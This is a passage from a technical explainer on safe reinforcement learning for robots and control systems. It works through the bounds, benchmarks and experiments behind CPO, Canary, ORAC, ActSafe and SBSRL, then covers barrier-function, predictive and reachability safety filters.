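Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the old one. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the second term is about 1,400. But if each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 100, so the bound does not rule out any possible cost. It would be informative only if ε were below about 0.07.

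The paper's experiments used γ = 0.995, which raises the second term to about 5,600 times ε, while the highest possible cost rises only to 200. If ε stayed at 1, reducing the excess to 1 in the first example would require steps 1,400 times smaller. ε also shrinks as the two policies become more alike, but not reliably, because the trust region limits the average difference between the policies, while ε depends on the single worst state. A policy could change completely in a rare state next to the buffer and still lie inside the trust region.

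Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would keep every policy within the limit if the first policy was within it. They rejected it for practical use because its steps would be too small when γ is close to 1. The proofs assume exact knowledge of the costs and advantages, but CPO estimates them from samples and solves a linearised version of the problem.

In practice, CPO exceeded the cost limit by much less than its bound allows. It kept the average cost near the limit on all the tasks, which involved a point mass, the ant and a simple humanoid, and its cost spiked less often than the Lagrangian method's. This was partly because, in most tasks, CPO limited an inflated cost that included the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 to 20 steps. Without this safety margin, its policies came close to the limit but did not always meet it.

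CPO also needs a lot of data. Each update makes a small change to the policy and used 50,000 or 100,000 steps. For the cart, 50,000 steps would be 100 ten-second trials, whereas PILCO learned the whole task in at most ten trials.

### Millions of steps on the benchmarks

The standard benchmark for these methods began as OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019). It has 18 simulated tasks whose layout changes randomly between trials, so a robot cannot memorise a safe route. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei recommended judging methods by the final policy's reward, its cost, and the average cost over all of training. They were surprised to find that CPO did poorly compared with Lagrangian methods, even though the latter do not bound the cost of intermediate policies.

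These results are now mostly of historical interest. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a successor benchmark that more recent work uses. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), the benchmark's navigation tasks assign costs for events such as touching or displacing hazards and leaving safe regions, and its velocity tasks assign costs for going too fast.

In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) trained policies for 5 million steps, or 12,500 trials of 400 steps. In PointGoal1 the robot had to reach a target among fixed obstacles, and in PointButton1 it had to press the right button while also avoiding moving obstacles. The limit was an average cost of 10 per trial. A standard algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC) with a Lagrangian multiplier, still exceeded this limit after training, with average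 costs of 15.5 in PointGoal1 and 19.7 in PointButton1.

These numbers describe the finished policies. A learner that stayed exactly at the limit throughout training would comply fully and still accumulate a total cost of 125,000 over the 12,500 trials, at one unit for each collision, wrong button or step in a hazard zone. The real total is harder to find because many benchmark studies compare only the final policy's reward and cost, as *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes, and leave out the average cost over training that Ray and colleagues recommended.

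### When the average hides a catastrophe

Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 99 trials and destroys the machine in the hundredth, at a cost of 1,000. Its average cost is 10, so the policy meets a limit of 25, as policy A met its limit in the cart example.

Rare events also make the average cost hard to measure. If the catastrophe occurred in 3% of trials, the true average would be 30 and the policy would exceed the limit. But about 42% of batches of 100 trials would contain at most two catastrophes and so have an average of 20 or less. After such a batch, a Lagrangian learner would reduce its penalty on cost.

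Risk-averse methods limit the bad outcomes instead of the average. A common choice is to limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst 5% of trials, or another chosen share. For the policy with one catastrophe in a hundred trials, that average is 200, far above the limit of 25. The average over the worst half is only 20, so a CVaR limit of 25 over that share would accept the policy. A chance constraint that allows 2% of trials to exceed the limit would also accept it, however large the cost of the catastrophe.

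Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, enforce such a chance constraint through the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost. Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability that the cost exceeds a limit ℓ above the mean:

P(cost > ℓ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (ℓ − μ)²).

This inequality holds for every distribution with that mean and standard deviation, so it is very conservative. To guarantee a probability of at most 2%, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit, whereas about two would be enough for a Gaussian. In the example, σ is about 99.5 and the inequality gives a bound of 98%, although the true probability is 1%. The Canary method would reject this policy.

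Canary builds this condition into CPO's update. Tangri and Calliess compared it in simulation with CPO, a version of CPO that limits the CVaR, and PPO, a standard method without constraints. In this comparison, CPO counted a cost of 1 for each trial above the limit instead of limiting the average cost. The target was at most 2% of trials above the limit. The table gives averages over the second half of training in 30 runs, for an ant with a limited battery and a navigation task adapted from Safety-Gymnasium.

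| Method | Ant: trials above limit | Ant: reward | Navigation: trials above limit | Navigation: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 69.4% | 1,321 | 51.2% | 69.0 |
| CPO | 3.0% | 203 | 6.0% | 12.1 |
| CVaR version of CPO | 3.8% | 123 | 1.5% | 6.4 |
| Canary | 0.2% | 81 | 1.1% | 4.0 |

Canary was the safest in both tasks and earned the least reward. On a third task, a 4 × 4 grid with icy tiles, it also met the target on average, but 4 of 30 runs did not. The same was true of the navigation task. In a separate test on this small grid, Canary typically took about 20,000 steps just to cut the share of trials above the limit from 30% to 10%.

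The ant and navigation policies never quite satisfied Canary's condition, which requires the mean cost to be seven standard deviations below the limit. Their mean costs were typically six and five standard deviations below it, respectively. If the costs were Gaussian, they would exceed the limit about once in a billion trials for the ant and once in ten million for the navigation task. The true rates were about two million and thirty thousand times higher, so using the conservative Cantelli's inequality was partly justified.

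Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's worst-case bound to Canary, but the extended bound also grows without limit as the discount factor for costs approaches 1, and their experiments set this factor to exactly 1. Canary also needs trials that provide information about the cost even when no catastrophe occurs, such as trials in which a battery drains a little at every step. In the example with 99 trials at zero, a batch without the catastrophe has a mean and standard deviation of zero, so Canary would accept the policy, as would any other method.

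### Why cautious learners explore too little

A risk-averse learner can also become too cautious to discover the safe solution. McCarthy and colleagues show this with a small maze that has two routes to the goal. The short route has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is there, and the long route always has a cost of 4. The learner should keep its average cost over the worst 5% of trials within a limit of 5.

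If the guard is there 15% of the time, the short route has an average cost of 4.7. A learner that limits only the average cost can therefore take it, and SAC with a multiplier did so in every run. A risk-averse learner should take the long route, but Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which applies the multiplier to the CVaR, often stayed away from the goal instead of taking either route. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to WCSAC overestimating the cost of the long route, an error it cannot correct while it avoids that route.

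Their remedy, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), changes only how the learner chooses actions during training. It makes the learner averse to uncertainty from chance events, such as the guard, and optimistic about uncertainty from lack of data. The first kind remains however much the learner knows, and ORAC represents it by predicting the whole distribution of future costs. ORAC estimates the second kind from disagreement within an ensemble of networks.

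At each step, ORAC shifts the policy's average action towards higher values of

(reward estimate + β_R × disagreement) − λ̄ × (worst-case cost estimate − β_C × disagreement).

An action with an unknown outcome therefore looks more rewarding and less dangerous than the average estimate suggests. The weight λ̄ is the usual multiplier λ plus the optimistic cost estimate minus the limit, and ORAC sets it to zero if the result is negative. With λ = 1 and a limit of 5, an estimate of 4.5 gives a weight of 0.5, and an estimate of 7 gives a weight of 3. The allowed shift shrinks to zero by the end of training, and the final policy acts without it.

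When the guard was present 15% of the time, ORAC found the long route in all ten runs and WCSAC in six. At 10%, ORAC found it in eight and WCSAC in three. ORAC needed an average of 230,000 steps at 15% and 263,000 at 10%, counting each failed run as 500,000. Even so, McCarthy and colleagues had to place a small extra reward in one corner of the maze to draw the learners towards the long route.

The advantage was much smaller on Safety-Gymnasium. The table shows results for learners required to keep the average cost of the worst half of trials below 10, with SAC for comparison.

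| | PointGoal1: reward | PointGoal1: mean cost | PointGoal1: worst half | PointButton1: reward | PointButton1: mean cost | PointButton1: worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with multiplier | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 29.4 |
| WCSAC | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| ORAC | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 |

Limiting the cost of the worst half of trials, instead of the average over all trials, cut the mean cost by about two thirds and reduced reward very little. The differences between WCSAC and ORAC are mostly smaller than the variation between runs. On PointButton1, ORAC met the limit and WCSAC narrowly missed it, but both missed the stricter limit on the worst quarter of trials.

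Risk aversion reduced reward more in a simulated building, where the learner had to keep the temperature comfortable through random power cuts while drawing little electricity from the grid. SAC scored −606 but exceeded its cost limit. WCSAC and ORAC met the limit even in the worst 5% of trials, but scored −1,418 and −1,299. ORAC's optimistic exploration therefore recovered only about 15% of the reward that WCSAC lost relative to SAC. Training took 3 million one-hour steps, which would be more than 340 years in a real building.

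ORAC's optimism about cost draws the learner to actions whose danger it has not yet measured, which is the opposite of SafeOpt's caution. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that neither ORAC nor WCSAC guarantees safe exploration, and that both aim only for a policy that is safe after training.

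## Exploring under every model the data still allow

Policy-gradient methods have to run a policy to measure its performance, but a learner with a dynamics model can predict it beforehand. If the model also represents the range of dynamics consistent with the data, the learner can reject every policy that might perform too poorly.

For the car with uncertain brakes, the data allowed any maximum braking between 6 and 9 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, braking fully with 28 metres left looks safe under the average model, in which the car stops in 26.7 metres, but with the weakest brakes in that range it needs just over 33. A learner that checks every model therefore rejects this policy and accepts braking fully with 35 metres left.

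The trial should also be informative. Gentle braking from 70 metres is safe, but every model in the set predicts the same result, so the trial cannot rule any of them out. Full braking from 35 metres is just as safe and measures the unknown quantity directly.

Yang and colleagues apply this principle to small, noise-free grids of states. ActSafe and SBSRL extend it to continuous states and noisy dynamics, and limit the expected total cost of a trial to d, as in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

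### ActSafe: safe trials chosen for information

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, model each state variable with a Gaussian process (GP). After n trials, the set of plausible models M_n contains every function that lies inside all the confidence bands so far. If J_c(π, f) is the expected cost of policy π under dynamics f, the pessimistic cost of the policy is

P_n(π) = the highest J_c(π, f) for any f in M_n.

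As long as the true dynamics belong to M_n, the real cost cannot exceed P_n(π).

The learner starts with a set of policies known to be safe and adds a new policy π if some policy π′ already in the set satisfies

P_n(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

Here D is an upper bound on how much higher π's cost could be than π′'s, given how far their actions differ. SafeOpt uses a similar rule to certify new controller gains, but here the rule applies to whole policies. D is very strict. If a trial has 100 steps, the cost is at most 1 per step, the noise is 0.1, and the next state shifts by as much as the action does, then D stays below 1 only when the two policies agree to within about 0.00001 in every action.

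In its first phase, ActSafe ignores reward and runs the safe policy with the highest expected total uncertainty, the sum of the GP's standard deviations along the trajectory. It predicts this uncertainty under the plausible model that makes the trial most informative, but still computes cost under the plausible model that makes cost highest. As and colleagues prove that the gap between a policy's predicted and real cost is at most proportional to this total uncertainty. Informative trials therefore lower the pessimistic cost of policies that visit similar states, so new policies can enter the safe set. A learner that only maximized reward might never run these trials, and the best policy could stay outside the set forever.

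In the second phase, ActSafe looks for the safe policy with the highest reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it runs in either phase meets the cost limit. The proof assumes Gaussian noise, known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and costs, a known bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics, and at least one safe policy at the start.

The theorem also limits the length of the first phase. The reward comes within ε of the best policy reachable in H expansions of the safe set after n* trials, where n* is the smallest number for which

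n*/(γ·β⁴) ≥ (H + 1)·T⁶·K/ε².

T is the number of steps per trial, γ measures how much one can learn about the dynamics from the data, β is the width of the confidence bands, and K collects the remaining constants. As and colleagues believe this is the first result for model-based learning with continuous states and actions to cover both safety and the number of trials. The bound is too large to be of practical use. For trials of 100 steps, T⁶ is a trillion, and doubling the length of a trial multiplies the bound by at least 64. H may also be large, since each expansion can change the actions only slightly.

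### From ten trials to camera images

The exact algorithm cannot run on a continuous system because nobody can list all safe policies or compute the worst plausible model. The practical version drops the rule with D and accepts any policy whose estimated worst-case cost is within the limit. With GPs, it estimates that cost by simulating trajectories and taking the highest cost among them. Each simulation draws a new random next state at every step, so model errors partly cancel instead of accumulating, as they did for the car with the unknown sideways pull.

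As and colleagues tested this version on a simulated pendulum and cart-pole. The pendulum incurred a cost whenever its angular velocity exceeded 6, and the limit on the total cost was zero, so no violation was allowed at any step. The cart could move up to 0.5 from the middle without incurring a cost. ActSafe explored for ten trials and then used the learned model to plan a swing-up. It incurred no cost while exploring, but a version that relied on the GP mean did, as did OPAX, an exploration method without a safety limit. ActSafe's caution reduced its final reward.

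For camera images, an ensemble of neural networks replaces the GP. The learner adds λ times the networks' disagreement to the predicted cost. This estimate is pessimistic for a suitable λ, but the experiments used a λ chosen by hand. The learner then improves the policy with a solver whose penalty grows steeply as the predicted cost approaches the limit.

On the Safety Gym tasks, the limit was an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step trial. ActSafe exceeded it far less than Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and two other methods that learn from images, and earned slightly less reward than the best of them, LAMBDA. But violations did not count during a warm-up that took the first 200,000 of 5 million steps, equivalent to 200 trials. The model needed the warm-up because a network with random weights cannot usefully predict danger.

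Exploring for information mattered most when the reward was rare. In three tasks that rewarded the robot only near its goal, ActSafe did much better than a version that pursued only the reward. On a cart-pole task with a similarly rare reward, the safety limit also seems to have helped. ActSafe had learned enough after a million steps of exploration, while OPAX, which could also explore unsafe states, needed 1.25 million. As and colleagues attribute this difference to ActSafe having a smaller region to explore.

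### SBSRL: a finite list of models

The guarantee of ActSafe depends on a worst case that the practical version only estimates. Vignola and colleagues replace the infinite set of plausible models with a finite list that a computer can check. Their method, SBSRL (sampling-based safe reinforcement learning), draws M complete functions from the GP before learning starts. It then repeats these steps:

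1. Clip each sampled function to the current confidence bands.
2. Find the policy with the highest expected reward under the GP mean, among those that meet two conditions. Its expected cost must be at most d − Δ_ζ under every one of the M functions, and its expected total uncertainty must reach a threshold.
3. Run this policy for one trial and refit the GP.

When no policy meets both conditions, exploration ends. The learner then drops the uncertainty condition and returns the best policy that meets the cost condition.

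Clipping uses the new data without sampling new functions. Suppose one sampled function predicts braking of 10 metres per second squared, the band runs from 6 to 9, and the true value is 8. Clipping changes the prediction to 9, which halves its error. If the true value lies inside the band, clipping never increases a prediction's error.

The safety proof requires at least one sampled function to be within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics, for every state variable and at every point. The learner cannot know which function this is, so it enforces the limit under all of them. The margin Δ_ζ covers the remaining difference in cost between the close function and the real system:

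Δ_ζ = ζ·√d_x·T²·C_max/σ_w,

where d_x is the number of state variables, C_max the highest cost per step and σ_w the standard deviation of the noise.

The close function and the true dynamics predict next states at most ζ√d_x apart. Because the noise blurs this difference, the difference at one step can change the expected cost of the rest of the trial by at most a fraction ζ√d_x/σ_w of the highest possible total, T·C_max. Adding these changes over T steps gives the factor T². Since the bound is divided by σ_w, less noise requires a larger margin. Vignola and colleagues mention an alternative proof that does not need Gaussian noise, but its bound on the number of trials grows exponentially with the length of a trial.

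### How close, and how many

The margin has to be smaller than the slack Δ, the amount by which some initially known policy stays below the cost limit. As an illustration, take four state variables, 100 steps per trial, a cost of up to 1 per step, noise of 0.1 and a slack of 1. Then ζ must be below

0.1 · 1/(√4 · 100² · 1) = 0.000005.

If the closest function were instead within 0.01 of the truth, the margin would be 2,000. Because a trial's cost cannot exceed 100, no policy would pass.

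The number of functions comes from a result by Prajapat and colleagues, which Vignola and colleagues adapt to functions drawn before any data arrive. Let exp(−φ) be the probability that a random function with mean zero stays within ζ of zero everywhere. The number φ is called the small-ball exponent. If the true dynamics differ from the prior model by a function with RKHS norm at most B, the probability that one draw is close to the truth in a single state variable is at least exp(−B²/2 − φ). For all d_x variables at once, it is at least

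p = exp(−d_x·(B²/2 + φ)).

All M draws miss with probability at most (1 − p)^M, so keeping this below δ requires

M ≥ log δ/log(1 − p).

As a second example, let δ = 0.01, B = 2 and φ = 3. With one state variable, p is about 0.0067 and 682 functions are enough. With four state variables, p is about two in a billion and the learner needs about 2.2 billion functions.

These two illustrations cannot describe the same system, at least if the kernel has a typical variation of α = 1, as in the earlier examples. The chance that a function stays within 0.000005 of zero at any single point is about 4 in a million, and the chance that it does so everywhere can be no higher. The exponent φ is therefore at least 12.4, and the formula requires more than 10²⁵ functions for four state variables. A more accurate prior model reduces this number, but with α = 0.001 the same argument still gives a minimum of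 about 54 trillion.

The exponent also depends on how smooth the dynamics are. For the squared-exponential kernel, which produces very smooth functions, Prajapat and colleagues use an upper bound on φ that grows as (log 1/ζ)^(1+d), where d is the number of inputs. For the Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, the bound grows as (1/ζ)^(d/ν), where ν measures smoothness. With the cart's five inputs and ν = 2.5, dividing ζ by 10 multiplies this bound by 100.

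### Exploration as a constraint

Many learners encourage exploration by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the reward. A learner keeps exploring irrelevant states if the bonus is too large and settles on a policy too early if it is too small. ActSafe avoids choosing a bonus by separating exploration from reward, but it gives up reward in its early trials. SBSRL only requires each trial to be informative enough. If the policy with the highest reward already meets this requirement, SBSRL chooses the same policy it would have chosen without it.

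The condition also provides a stopping rule. As long as the confidence bands contain the truth, the initially safe policies always pass the cost check, so the search can fail only when no safe policy has enough uncertainty left. At that point, the learner can accurately predict the reward and cost of every policy in its safe set.

To guarantee a reward within ε of the target, the threshold has to be

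ε·σ_w/(2·G_max·T·β),

where G_max is the larger of the highest cost and the highest reward per step. In the example with four state variables, δ = 0.01, B = 2 and rewards of at most 1 per step, β is at least 5.7. For ε = 1, exploration continues until the total uncertainty over 100 steps is below 0.00009 for every safe policy, or less than one millionth per step on average. Even if the learner took all its measurements at a single point, noise of 0.1 means that it would need about 13 billion of them to know the dynamics there that precisely. If α = 1, exploration therefore lasts at least 130 million trials. The theorem's upper limit on the number of trials is far higher, and like ActSafe's it contains a factor of T⁶.

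### What the theorems require

The safety theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The noise is Gaussian, independent from step to step, and has a known standard deviation.
- The designer supplies a prior model and a bound B on the RKHS norm of its error, which is as hard to justify here as in SafeOpt.
- At least one policy has an expected cost of at most d − Δ under every function within B·√k(z, z) of the prior model.

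The last assumption requires a good prior model. With B = 2 and α = 1, the starting policy has to be safe even if every prediction is wrong by up to 2 units. If one state variable is the cart's position in metres, the policy has to be safe even under models in which the cart ends up 2 metres from its predicted position after a single step. ActSafe's theorem assumes only that the starting policies are safe on the real system, but its practical version also requires them to pass the check under every plausible model.

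Under these assumptions, all policies that SBSRL runs meet the cost limit with probability at least 1 − 2δ. One δ covers the chance that the confidence bands miss the true dynamics, and the other covers the chance that no sampled function is close to the true dynamics.

The optimality theorem also requires that the prior model and the kernel be Lipschitz continuous, and that the information γ grow slowly enough with the number of measurements. The growth condition holds for squared-exponential kernels and sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels if their inputs stay bounded. Under these conditions, SBSRL stops after finitely many trials. Its final policy performs within ε of the best policy that stays below the cost limit by more than ε + Δ_ζ and can be reached from an initially safe policy along a continuous path of policies that keep the same margin. As with Yang and colleagues' feasible zones,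 the learner cannot reach safe policies that are separated from the initially safe ones by unsafe policies.

None of this guarantees that any single trial or step is safe. The probability 1 − 2δ refers to errors in the model, and the limit still applies to the average cost. Policy A in the cart example also met that limit. Vignola and colleagues leave limits at each step for learned policies to future work, while Prajapat and colleagues' planning controller provides such limits.

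The theorems also assume that each trial has a fixed length and starts from the same distribution of states. Vignola and colleagues leave the problem of learning without resets open as well.

### Thirty functions instead of billions

Vignola and colleagues first tested SBSRL with GPs on the simulated pendulum and cart-pole, using five random seeds for each. They gave it some recorded data on the cart-pole to make the first trial safe, but none on the pendulum. SBSRL earned close to the highest possible reward and stayed within the cost limit in every trial. A version that enforced the limit only under the GP mean exceeded it on both tasks.

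On the pendulum, SBSRL also reached a good policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe that only explored for their first three or five trials. The exploration condition made little difference in the first trial because the policy with the highest reward was already informative. SBSRL was not very sensitive to the threshold, which Vignola and colleagues set by hand and kept constant. No policy could reach a very high threshold, so exploration ended early, while a very low one made learning take longer.

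These tests used 30 sampled trajectories for each candidate plan, with a new random draw at every step, as in ActSafe. The theory does not cover this kind of sampling. The planner also subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward when a sampled trajectory exceeded the cost limit, instead of strictly enforcing the limit.

| | Safety theorem | GP tests | Neural-network tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 2.2 billion in the example with φ = 3 | 30 | 5 |
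| Where they come from | functions drawn once from the prior | new random draw at every step | networks trained on recorded data |
| How the limit applies | strictly, under every model | through a fixed penalty | through adjustable multipliers |
| Guarantee for expected cost | yes | no | no |

In a separate comparison, Vignola and colleagues also ran two other versions. One is the version described in the theory, again with only 30 functions, and the other draws new functions from the updated GP after each trial. The last column for each task shows the largest amount by which any test run exceeded the cost limit, averaged over five seeds.

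| Sampling method | Pendulum: reward | Pendulum: largest excess | Cart-pole: reward | Cart-pole: largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions drawn once, then clipped | −190.3 | 0 | −274.8 | 0 |
| New functions after each trial, then clipped | −195.6 | 0 | −275.1 | 0.025 |
| New random draw at every step | −185.5 | 0 | −274.8 | 0 |

The sampling method hardly mattered on these two tasks. The theorem does not explain why 30 functions were enough. With φ = 3 and B = 2, it guarantees only an 18% chance that one of 30 functions is close to the truth for a single state variable, and about a 1 in 16 million chance for four state variables.

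A likely reason is that, for safety, it is enough if at least one sampled function predicts a cost as high as the real one for the policy in question, even if no function is close to the truth everywhere. If the real dynamics were another draw from the same distribution, a policy chosen in advance would cost more in reality than under all 30 functions only about once in 31 cases. The search makes this less reassuring, because it looks for policies that pass the check and may find one whose cost all 30 functions underestimate.

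### Five networks on a race car

Because GPs become slow to fit with many measurements, Vignola and colleagues used five neural networks for larger systems and enforced the cost limit under each network separately. They measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. Unlike in the GP version, the learner also had to estimate the reward and cost functions from data.

They tested this version on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind an obstacle made of tyres. The controller acted 60 times a second. Because the motors and the motion-capture cameras respond with a delay, the learner received a short history of measurements and actions at each step, 45 numbers in all. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the limit of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres.

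Before online learning began, a safe but mediocre policy drove the car for 25,000 steps, or about seven minutes, and the networks trained on the recorded data. SBSRL then ran for 75 trials with each of three random seeds. It earned more reward than the initial policy and kept its cost within the limit throughout. A version that used the average of the networks' cost estimates started from the same data but had higher costs during training.

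Trusting the mean model also led to violations in the pendulum and cart-pole tests. But three seeds on one car and one obstacle course provide little evidence about rare failures, and the published cost curves average over the seeds.

Vignola and colleagues did more runs in simulation. On five tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, they trained five initial models and ran online learning five times from each. SBSRL stayed within the cost limit in all trials and earned more reward than SOOPER, a safe method built around an existing policy. The same kind of learner without a cost check exceeded the limit on some tasks. The initial models could be trained on data recorded from an unsafe policy, so these results cover safety only after that data was collected.

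On the simulated cart-pole, five networks were enough to stay within the limit, and larger ensembles left a wider margin but slightly reduced the reward. No theorem relates the number of networks to the probability that one of them is close to the truth. The GP proof relies on functions that vary freely wherever there are no data, but networks trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake there. If the race car's seven minutes of driving contained no skid, all five networks might predict that it grips the road at any speed, and a dangerous policy would then look safe.

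## Safety filters that override the learner's actions

ActSafe and SBSRL check a whole policy before each trial and limit its average cost. A safety filter instead checks each action just before the machine carries it out. The learner proposes an action u_L, and the filter passes it on if, according to the filter's model, the machine could still stay within its limits forever afterward. Otherwise the filter substitutes a safe action, usually the one closest to u_L.

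The learner does not have to know about the limits, so a designer can combine a filter with any learning algorithm. Even the random actions at the start of training do no harm, provided that the filter's model is right. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, write that finding a filter is generally easier than finding a good policy, because the filter only has to keep the machine safe, not control it well.

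The filter needs an invariant set to determine which actions are safe. Designers usually get one from a barrier function, a backup plan or a reachability analysis.

### Barrier functions and the price of model error

A control barrier function h is positive inside the invariant set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter accepts only actions that keep h from falling too fast:

h(x′) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x), with γ between 0 and 1.

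If h starts out positive, it can shrink towards zero but never become negative.

Suppose a machine moves along a line towards a wall at x = 1, with

x′ = x + 0.1u + w,

where w is a disturbance that also covers whatever the model gets wrong. Let h = 1 − x and γ = ½, so that h may at most halve in one step. At x = 0.8, h is 0.2 and must still be at least 0.1 after the step, so the machine may move to 0.9 at most. Without any disturbance, the filter allows u up to 1. If the learner proposes 3, the machine executes 1.

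Now suppose the disturbance w can be as large as 0.05 in either direction. The filter must allow for the largest forward disturbance, so at x = 0.8 it requires 0.1u ≤ 0.05, and the limit drops to u = 0.5. From x = 0.9 the machine may move to 0.95 at most. The disturbance alone could take it there, so the filter allows no positive u. At x = 0.95 the filter requires a backward action, with u ≤ −0.25.

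Model error therefore shrinks the region the machine can use. With this rule, the machine cannot advance once its distance from the wall is twice the bound on w, so a bound of 0.2 would stop it at x = 0.6. Too small a bound is worse. If w can reach 0.15 but the filter uses a bound of 0.05, a machine commanded to stay at 0.9 can end up at 1.05, past the wall.

The motor also has to be strong enough to counteract the disturbance. If its strongest push away from the wall were u = −0.3, a steady disturbance of 0.05 would still move the machine 0.02 closer to the wall at every step, and no filter could prevent the collision.

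With several actuators, there are many permitted actions to choose from. For many machines the barrier condition is linear in the action, a·u ≤ b, where a and b depend on the current state. Finding the permitted action closest to u_L is then a quadratic program, a standard problem with a squared distance to minimise and linear constraints. With a single constraint the answer is a formula:

u = u_L − a·max(0, a·u_L − b)/‖a‖².

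The program has only as many unknowns as the machine has actuators, so it stays fast even if the state has many variables.

Finding a valid h is much harder. For the car, D minus the stopping distance, v²/2b, works. The distance D to the wall does not work by itself, because the brakes change the car's speed before they change its position. For a walking robot, there may be no known formula. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, call the search for barrier functions an active area of research and note that these functions do not guarantee that the required action is within the actuators' limits. A neural network can also serve as h, if someone can prove that the condition holds throughout the region.

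### A backup plan at every step

The predictive filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger needs no formula for the boundary of the invariant set. At each step it does the following:

1. It searches for a sequence of N actions that starts as close as possible to u_L, respects all limits in the model, and ends in a terminal set with a known safe controller, as in model predictive control.
2. It applies the first action of the sequence.
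3. At the next step it searches again. If it finds no new plan of full length, it uses a plan that is one step shorter, and after N failures in a row it hands over to the terminal controller.

For the car, the terminal set can be "standing still". Suppose the car drives at 20 metres per second, takes a new action every tenth of a second, and needs 25 metres to stop. If the learner proposes keeping this speed at 35 metres from the wall, the car will be 33 metres away after one step and can still brake to a stop. The filter finds this plan and allows the action. At 26 metres, the same action would leave only 24 metres, so the filter brakes instead.

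If the model is inexact, the machine will drift away from the plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits for later steps of the plan. After i steps, the share that they take off each limit is

ε_i = ε·(1 − ρ^(i/2))/(1 − ρ^(1/2)),

where ε reflects the size of the error in one step, and feedback can shrink an existing deviation by a factor of √ρ per step. In their experiment, ε was 0.02 and ρ was 0.99, so the limits shrank by 2% at the first step and by 38% at the twentieth. A plan of 58 steps would have had no room left at all. The filter also rejects plans that pass through states where the model is too uncertain, so the machine can only enter them once more data have improved the model.

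Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, for every ε, the machine stays within its limits at all times with a chosen probability if the model error is small enough. The theorem assumes that the filter finds a plan at the start, that the terminal set is safe, and that feedback can correct small deviations everywhere. It does not specify how small the error has to be. They suggest finding out by simulation, and they chose ε and ρ for the experiment this way.

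In the experiment, a simulated pendulum had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185 degrees on one side or −60 degrees on the other. The initial data came only from around the hanging position. The learner succeeded after eight episodes, or 30 seconds, without violating the limits. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learner exceeded the limits.

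In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations from the model assumptions can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second planning problem with soft limits, which always has a solution and steers the machine back to states where the original filter works.

### Playing against the worst disturbance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats safety as a game between the controller and a disturbance d. Let l(x) be the distance from the limit, negative beyond it. In discrete time, the value of the game satisfies

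V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over d of V(x′) }.

V(x) is the machine's smallest future distance from the limit, starting from state x, if the controller always takes the best action and the disturbance d is always the worst possible. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest invariant set that the bounds on d permit. Inside this set the learner can take any action, and the filter overrides it only at the boundary.

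In the wall example with w up to 0.05, this filter is less restrictive than the halving rule. A machine that has just reached x = 1 can still back away if its motor can produce u = −0.5. The filter therefore allows u up to 0.5 at x = 0.9 and stops forward motion only at 0.95. It loses half as much usable space as the halving rule for the same uncertainty, but it lets the machine approach the wall faster.

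Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues learn the bounds on d from data in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017). They assume an approximate model and use a Gaussian process (GP) to estimate how far the real machine deviates from it in each state. More data narrow the bounds and enlarge the safe set. During operation, their filter also compares new measurements with the bounds. If the measurements are inconsistent with the bounds, the filter intervenes earlier than the computed boundary requires.

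In one test of the method, a quadrotor learned to follow a vertical path close to the ground. It never crashed while learning, even though the safety analysis treated it as a simple point mass. When a fan produced an unfamiliar disturbance, the filter detected the mismatch and kept the quadrotor out of the uncertain region. Without this check, such a disturbance can drive the vehicle into the ground.

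The drawback is that computing V normally requires a grid over all states. With 100 values per variable, six state variables already give a trillion grid points, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at six variables. For larger systems, Fisac and colleagues point to methods that split the system into loosely connected parts. Training a neural network to approximate V also works for larger systems, but it gives up the guarantee.

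| | Barrier function | Predictive filter | Reachability filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model needed | dynamics, error bound, valid h | dynamics, error bound, terminal set | dynamics, bounds on the disturbance |
| Work beforehand | finding h | finding the terminal set | computing V on a grid |
| Work at each step | small quadratic program | planning N steps ahead | looking up V |
| Effect of more state variables | little at run time, but h is harder to find | longer planning time | exponential growth of the grid |

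### Can a filtered learner still find the best policy?

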